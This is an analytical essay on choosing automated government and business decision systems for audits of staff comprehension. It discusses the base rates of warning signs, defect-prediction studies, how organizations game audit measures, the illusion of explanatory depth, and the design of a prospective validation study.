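An audit office can question staff about only a few systems a year, so it needs a way to choose them. The earlier cases suggest many signs to look for, such as dormant code, rules with no legal source, and rulings that an agency neither appealed nor followed. But investigators found most of these signs after a failure, when they already knew what had gone wrong. An auditor who looked before a failure would also find them in systems that work well and that staff can explain.

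### Early signs, late signs and innocent causes

Some of these signs give early warning, while others appear only after a fault, a complaint or an appeal. Almost all can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | When it appears | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low truck factor | Before harm | A small system whose one expert has taught others | Question a colleague while the expert is away |
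| Dormant code that can still be triggered | Before harm | Staff keep it as a fallback | Ask when they last tested the fallback |
| Rules with no recorded legal source | Before harm | Technical rules that need none | Have a lawyer sort the rules first |
| Failed reconstruction audit | Before harm, if someone runs the audit in time | One lost file | See whether other cases fail for the same reason |
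| Legal advice left in draft | Often before harm | The agency dropped the plan | Find out whether the plan went ahead |
| Slow answers to applicants | After complaints | Understaffing | Time answers that don't involve the software |
| Long time to diagnosis | After a fault | A complicated system or scattered logs | Compare teams with similar systems and tools |
| Many decisions reversed on appeal | After harm | People bring new evidence | Count only reversals based on facts already on file |

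If the agency takes six weeks to explain why it refused Ines Holm's application, it may simply be short of staff. An auditor can check by asking how long the agency takes to answer a question about the application deadline. If that also takes six weeks, the delay is poor evidence that nobody understands the program.

Slow diagnosis has several causes too. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), an analysis of thirty software incidents, found that engineers had trouble investigating them because the systems were complex and diagnostic information was scattered across tools. A team that knows its system well could still be slow for those reasons.

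A warning sign that comes too late to help one person can still come early enough to help others. The March 2017 tribunal ruling against Robodebt's averaging came too late to prevent the debt in that case, but before most of the scheme's reviews.

### The missing healthy systems

Knight Capital, Robodebt and the Arkansas home-care program are well known because they failed and someone then had the power to demand documents. If people had ignored warnings in all three cases, that would show that ignored warnings are common among systems that fail, but not how often a system with ignored warnings goes on to fail. Measuring that would require counting ignored warnings in systems that never failed, which investigators have no reason to examine.

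The famous cases may not be typical failures. Investigators who know that Power Peg caused Knight's loss will keep looking until they find who could have noticed it. A program that wrongly refuses three people a week may never attract an inquiry, in which case nobody learns which signs preceded the errors.

Researchers have measured how often one of these signs, the loss of a project's core developers, appears in ordinary projects. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, calculated the truck factor of 36,464 open-source projects for each year of their history. In about 90% of the projects, all the core developers had at some point stopped contributing for at least a year, so an auditor who treated this as a warning would flag most ordinary projects.

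Many of those projects were in trouble, since only 27% of them later attracted a new core developer. Others may have been finished, because a program that needs no more changes also meets this definition of abandoned. Both figures could be very different at firms and agencies, which can pay someone to take over.

Commercial software also often passes from one group of engineers to another. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, by Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, reports that an average of 31 engineers worked on each component that Windows Vista inherited from earlier versions. Only two of them had worked on the same component in the previous release, Windows Server 2003. If Vista had failed as badly as Knight's router, an inquiry might well have cited that figure as an obvious warning.

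### How often a warning would be right

Suppose 10% of automated decision systems have lost comprehension. A sign appears in 80% of those systems, but also in 10% of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 80 of the 100 that have the problem and 90 of the 900 that don't. The share of flagged systems that really have the problem is:

80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47%

So an auditor who acted on this sign would be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the sign sounds accurate.

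All three inputs are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 2% of systems had lost comprehension, 14% of the flags would be correct. If 30% had, 77% would be. Studying failures can at best give an estimate of how often the sign appears in systems with the problem, not how often it appears in healthy ones. If 60% of healthy systems contained dormant code that someone could trigger, for instance, only 13% of the flagged systems would have lost comprehension, so using the sign would be little better than choosing systems at random.

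A second sign with the same accuracy helps a great deal if it errs independently of the first. That means a false alarm from one sign doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true of missed problems.

| The auditor flags a system if it has | Systems with the problem flagged (of 100) | Healthy systems flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sign | 80 | 90 | 47% |
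| Both signs, if independent | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both signs, if half of the first sign's false alarms also show the second | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| Either sign, if independent | 96 | 171 | 36% |

Requiring both signs makes the flags much more reliable, but the auditor then misses 36 of the 100 systems with the problem instead of 20.

The third row is probably more realistic than the second. A budget cut can leave an agency with outdated manuals and slow replies even if its remaining staff know the program perfectly, and the auditor would then count two warnings that have one innocent cause. The truck factor and the number of abandoned files will also often be wrong together, because both are calculated from a version history. An auditor would do better to combine a version history with an unrelated source, such as a law firm's invoices or staff predictions about altered cases.

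A 47% chance that a flagged system has the problem is far too low to justify a fine. But it is quite a good reason to spend a day asking staff to explain 20 decisions, because a randomly chosen system would have only a 10% chance. The audit office should also visit some unflagged systems at random. It would find a few of the 20 problem systems that the sign missed, and over several years it would learn how common the signs are in healthy systems.

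### Signs that predict software failures

The study of Windows Vista is probably the closest anyone has come to testing signs like these. Nagappan and colleagues calculated eight measures for each of Vista's 3,404 components, which together contained more than 50 million lines of code. The measures included how many engineers had changed the component, how many of those engineers had since left the company, how often the component had been edited, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose team had made at least three-quarters of the edits.

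They then fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the components and used it to predict which of the rest were prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the components the model flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone ones. A model based on code complexity flagged 66% of them, and one based on bugs found before release flagged 63%.

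Those are impressive results, but Microsoft could not have had this model when it released Vista, because the model learned from failures that happened after the release. To test it properly, the researchers would have had to fit it to one version of Windows and predict the failures of the next. They also predicted failures rather than loss of comprehension, and a system can have one without the other.

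The evidence on departures alone is mixed. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011) summarizes research by Mockus in which recent departures were associated with more customer-reported defects, while newcomers made no apparent difference. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser. After they adjusted for the number of people who shared responsibility for the code, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. An auditor therefore can't apply one company's threshold to another without checking that departures and defects are related in the same direction at both.

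### How organizations defeat the measures

Vista's engineers did not know anyone was measuring them. Once a regulator starts counting something, staff have a reason to improve the count whether or not they understand the system any better.

The truck factor is easy to manipulate. If Marta created a file and has changed it ten times, Jonas becomes its second author under the standard formula after nine edits, even if he only corrects spelling mistakes in the comments. An agency that wants fewer tribunal losses can concede every case it expects to lose, as Human Services tried to do when it reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. A team under pressure to diagnose faults quickly can write "configuration error" in the log after ten minutes without confirming the cause. An auditor can counter these tricks by reading the edits, counting settlements as well as rulings, and asking whether anyone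 reproduced the fault from its supposed cause.

Documents written for the auditor are harder to deal with because they may be accurate but incomplete. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the term "pathological coherence" for an account that is coherent only because its writers left out whatever didn't fit. They suggest checking whether the writers played down expert dissent or drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, a description of Holm's program that began after the payroll feed had delivered her payments could be clear and correct but would leave out the most likely source of errors.

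Staff can also rehearse their answers. If the agency knows that the auditor always asks about income refusals, a manager can teach two officers to recite the payment-date rule. To check for this, the auditor could ask ten familiar questions and ten new ones. Officers who get nine of the familiar questions right but only four of the new ones have probably memorized answers without learning how the program works.

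AI makes all of this easier, since it can produce a fluent manual or a plausible legal reason in seconds. Deloitte's review of Australia's job-seeker penalties shows that unchecked text can end up in a finished report. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI to summarize a legal case and complete citations, and said the tools had probably contributed to the report's errors. The department complained that nobody had told it AI was used.

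In the invented court quotation, according to a journalist's query also released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the judge in Deanna Amato's case explained that an official needs evidence that a debt is owed. This is close enough to what the case established that a reader could easily accept it. The errors came to light because Chris Rudge, the academic who exposed them, knew the work of a colleague credited with a nonexistent book. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the book's title "sounded preposterous".

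Bloomfield suggests giving reviewers a plausible but flawed automated output to see whether they notice. At Holm's agency, an auditor could hand an officer a well-written explanation that says the program counts wages in the month when people earn them. An officer who knows the program would object that it counted the payment of 1 October, which was almost entirely for work in September. This is a good test, as long as the auditor corrects the false explanation afterwards so it doesn't end up in the manual.

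### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people who give wrong answers will believe them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again.

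People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Training doesn't prevent this overestimation. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. An officer who has used the allowance program every day for ten years could easily make that mistake.

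More recent experiments suggest that the drop in managers' confidence would be a poor measure for an auditor who repeated the experiment. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. In their second experiment, the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the device people had explained and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the five they had not. Ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, in a comparison group that only copied out a description of a bedroom.

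A manager's confidence in the allowance program might drop after she fails to explain something unrelated, or just because the auditor asked twice. The drops are also small, so making firms explain one decision before they answer the Bank of England's survey question about their understanding might remove some overconfidence, but probably not much. The auditor should judge the explanation itself and largely ignore how confident anyone feels.

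Safety engineers have begun to apply this research to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It notes criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write well and to review. According to Bloomfield, the illusion of explanatory depth adds to that danger.

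Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a system sign a statement that they understand it well enough to make that decision. They would support the statement by showing they can reason about the case for approval, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, an official at Holm's agency could reasonably admit to not knowing how the payroll feed encrypts its data, but not knowing whether the feed overwrites old payments would be a reason to withhold approval.

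The list is the best part of the proposal, because it makes partial understanding acceptable and gives people less reason to bluff. But there is no evidence yet that it works. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them, so it is unknown how many managers would pass or whether those who did would make better decisions.

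### Is it enough to test the results?

Some people would argue that an organization should simply check whether its decisions are right, not whether it can explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism, and it helped their patients. People also rely on experienced nurses and judges who can't fully explain how they reach their conclusions. A rule that everyone understands may be less accurate than a model that nobody can explain. If the model approves more of the people who should be approved, insisting on the rule harms those it wrongly refuses.

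Even scientists often lack the kind of understanding that auditors might demand. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists' explanations may not be so different. Science works anyway, partly because scientists know how to draw on other people's understanding.

Checking a system's results would also have caught some of the failures described earlier. Human Services' own comparison of averaged debts with manual calculations was reason enough to abandon Robodebt. Holm's agency could compare a sample of refusals with applicants' annual incomes, and would soon find people like her even if nobody could read the code.

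Those checks worked, or would work, because someone could determine the right answer without using the program. That is often the hard part. Before the agency can compare refusals with annual incomes, somebody has to decide that "average monthly income" in the statute means income averaged over a year. A lender can see whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. In the pneumonia data, asthma's danger was hidden because the recorded outcomes were good.

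Unlike the way aspirin works, a public decision must also be lawful, and a good result doesn't make it so. Some of the job seekers whose payments Australia unlawfully cancelled might have lost them anyway if an official had considered their circumstances. They were still entitled to that consideration, but a test that looked only at results would have counted their cases as correct.

Rare errors are also hard to detect. To rule out an error that affects one decision in 100,000, with 95% confidence, an agency would have to check about 300,000 decisions and find no errors. Knight could have checked every order its router sent in 2011 and learned nothing about Power Peg, because Power Peg was not running then.

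The comparison with drugs is weakest for programs that change. A tablet sold today contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial. But an agency may change its program every month, and if checking enough decisions takes four months, it will have replaced the version it was testing before the check is finished. Staff who understand the program can work out which earlier results still apply after a change. Without them, the agency would have to restart its checks after every change.

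Testing the results is probably enough for some systems. A program that suggests which letters to open first makes many small decisions, staff can see when it is wrong, and a mistake does little harm. For a program that stops people's income, an agency needs both kinds of test. Keil's point about scientists still applies there, because no single official has to understand everything. But someone in the organization must be able to answer each question, and the others need to know who.

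### A study that would test the signs in advance

To find out whether the signs work, researchers would have to score many systems now and wait to see which ones fail. No study of automated decisions appears to have done this, but it looks feasible.

The researchers would start from a complete list, such as every automated system that a group of benefits agencies and lenders uses, because volunteers might mostly be organizations that were proud of their systems. They would collect the easy-to-collect signs for 600 systems. If a sign flagged 17% of them, as in the earlier example, the researchers would follow the roughly 100 flagged systems and another 100 chosen at random from the rest. At the start, testers who didn't know which systems were flagged would ask staff to explain past decisions and predict what the system would decide in altered cases. This would show within months how well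 the signs match what staff actually understand.

Testing whether either predicts harm would take longer. The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as an incident, for example an error that affects at least 50 people and lasts more than a week. They would also publish their predictions before collecting results. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends this practice, called preregistration, as a way to expose false understanding. The people who classify the incidents would not see the scores.

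If 25% of the flagged systems and 10% of the others had an incident within four years, 100 systems in each group would give the study about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 5% and 2%, the study would need nearly 600 systems in each group for the same chance. It should count moderately serious errors, because disasters like Knight's are too rare.

A study testing the warning signs can't rely on organizations to report their own incidents. An organization that doesn't understand its system may not notice when the system goes wrong, and could end up with a cleaner record than an organization that understands its own. The researchers would have to recheck the same number of decisions from every system each year.

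They would also need to record each system's size, age, staffing, rate of change and earlier failures. At Meta, the number of earlier outages was among the best predictors of new ones, so a comprehension test is worth running only if it predicts incidents better than a simple count of past ones. Understaffing could cause both poor test scores and incidents. If so, the scores would still help in choosing which systems to audit, but teaching employees about the system might not prevent failures.

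To test whether repairing comprehension reduces incidents, the researchers could add a second set of poorly scoring systems and randomly choose half of them. The organizations running that half would receive the results and help with repairs. If their systems had no fewer incidents than the other half, the advice to repair comprehension would be in doubt, even if the signs had predicted failures well. In every group, the researchers would have to report any error that was already harming people as soon as they found it. They would count such errors in the results for the starting date but not as later incidents, since the signs could not have predicted something that had already happened.
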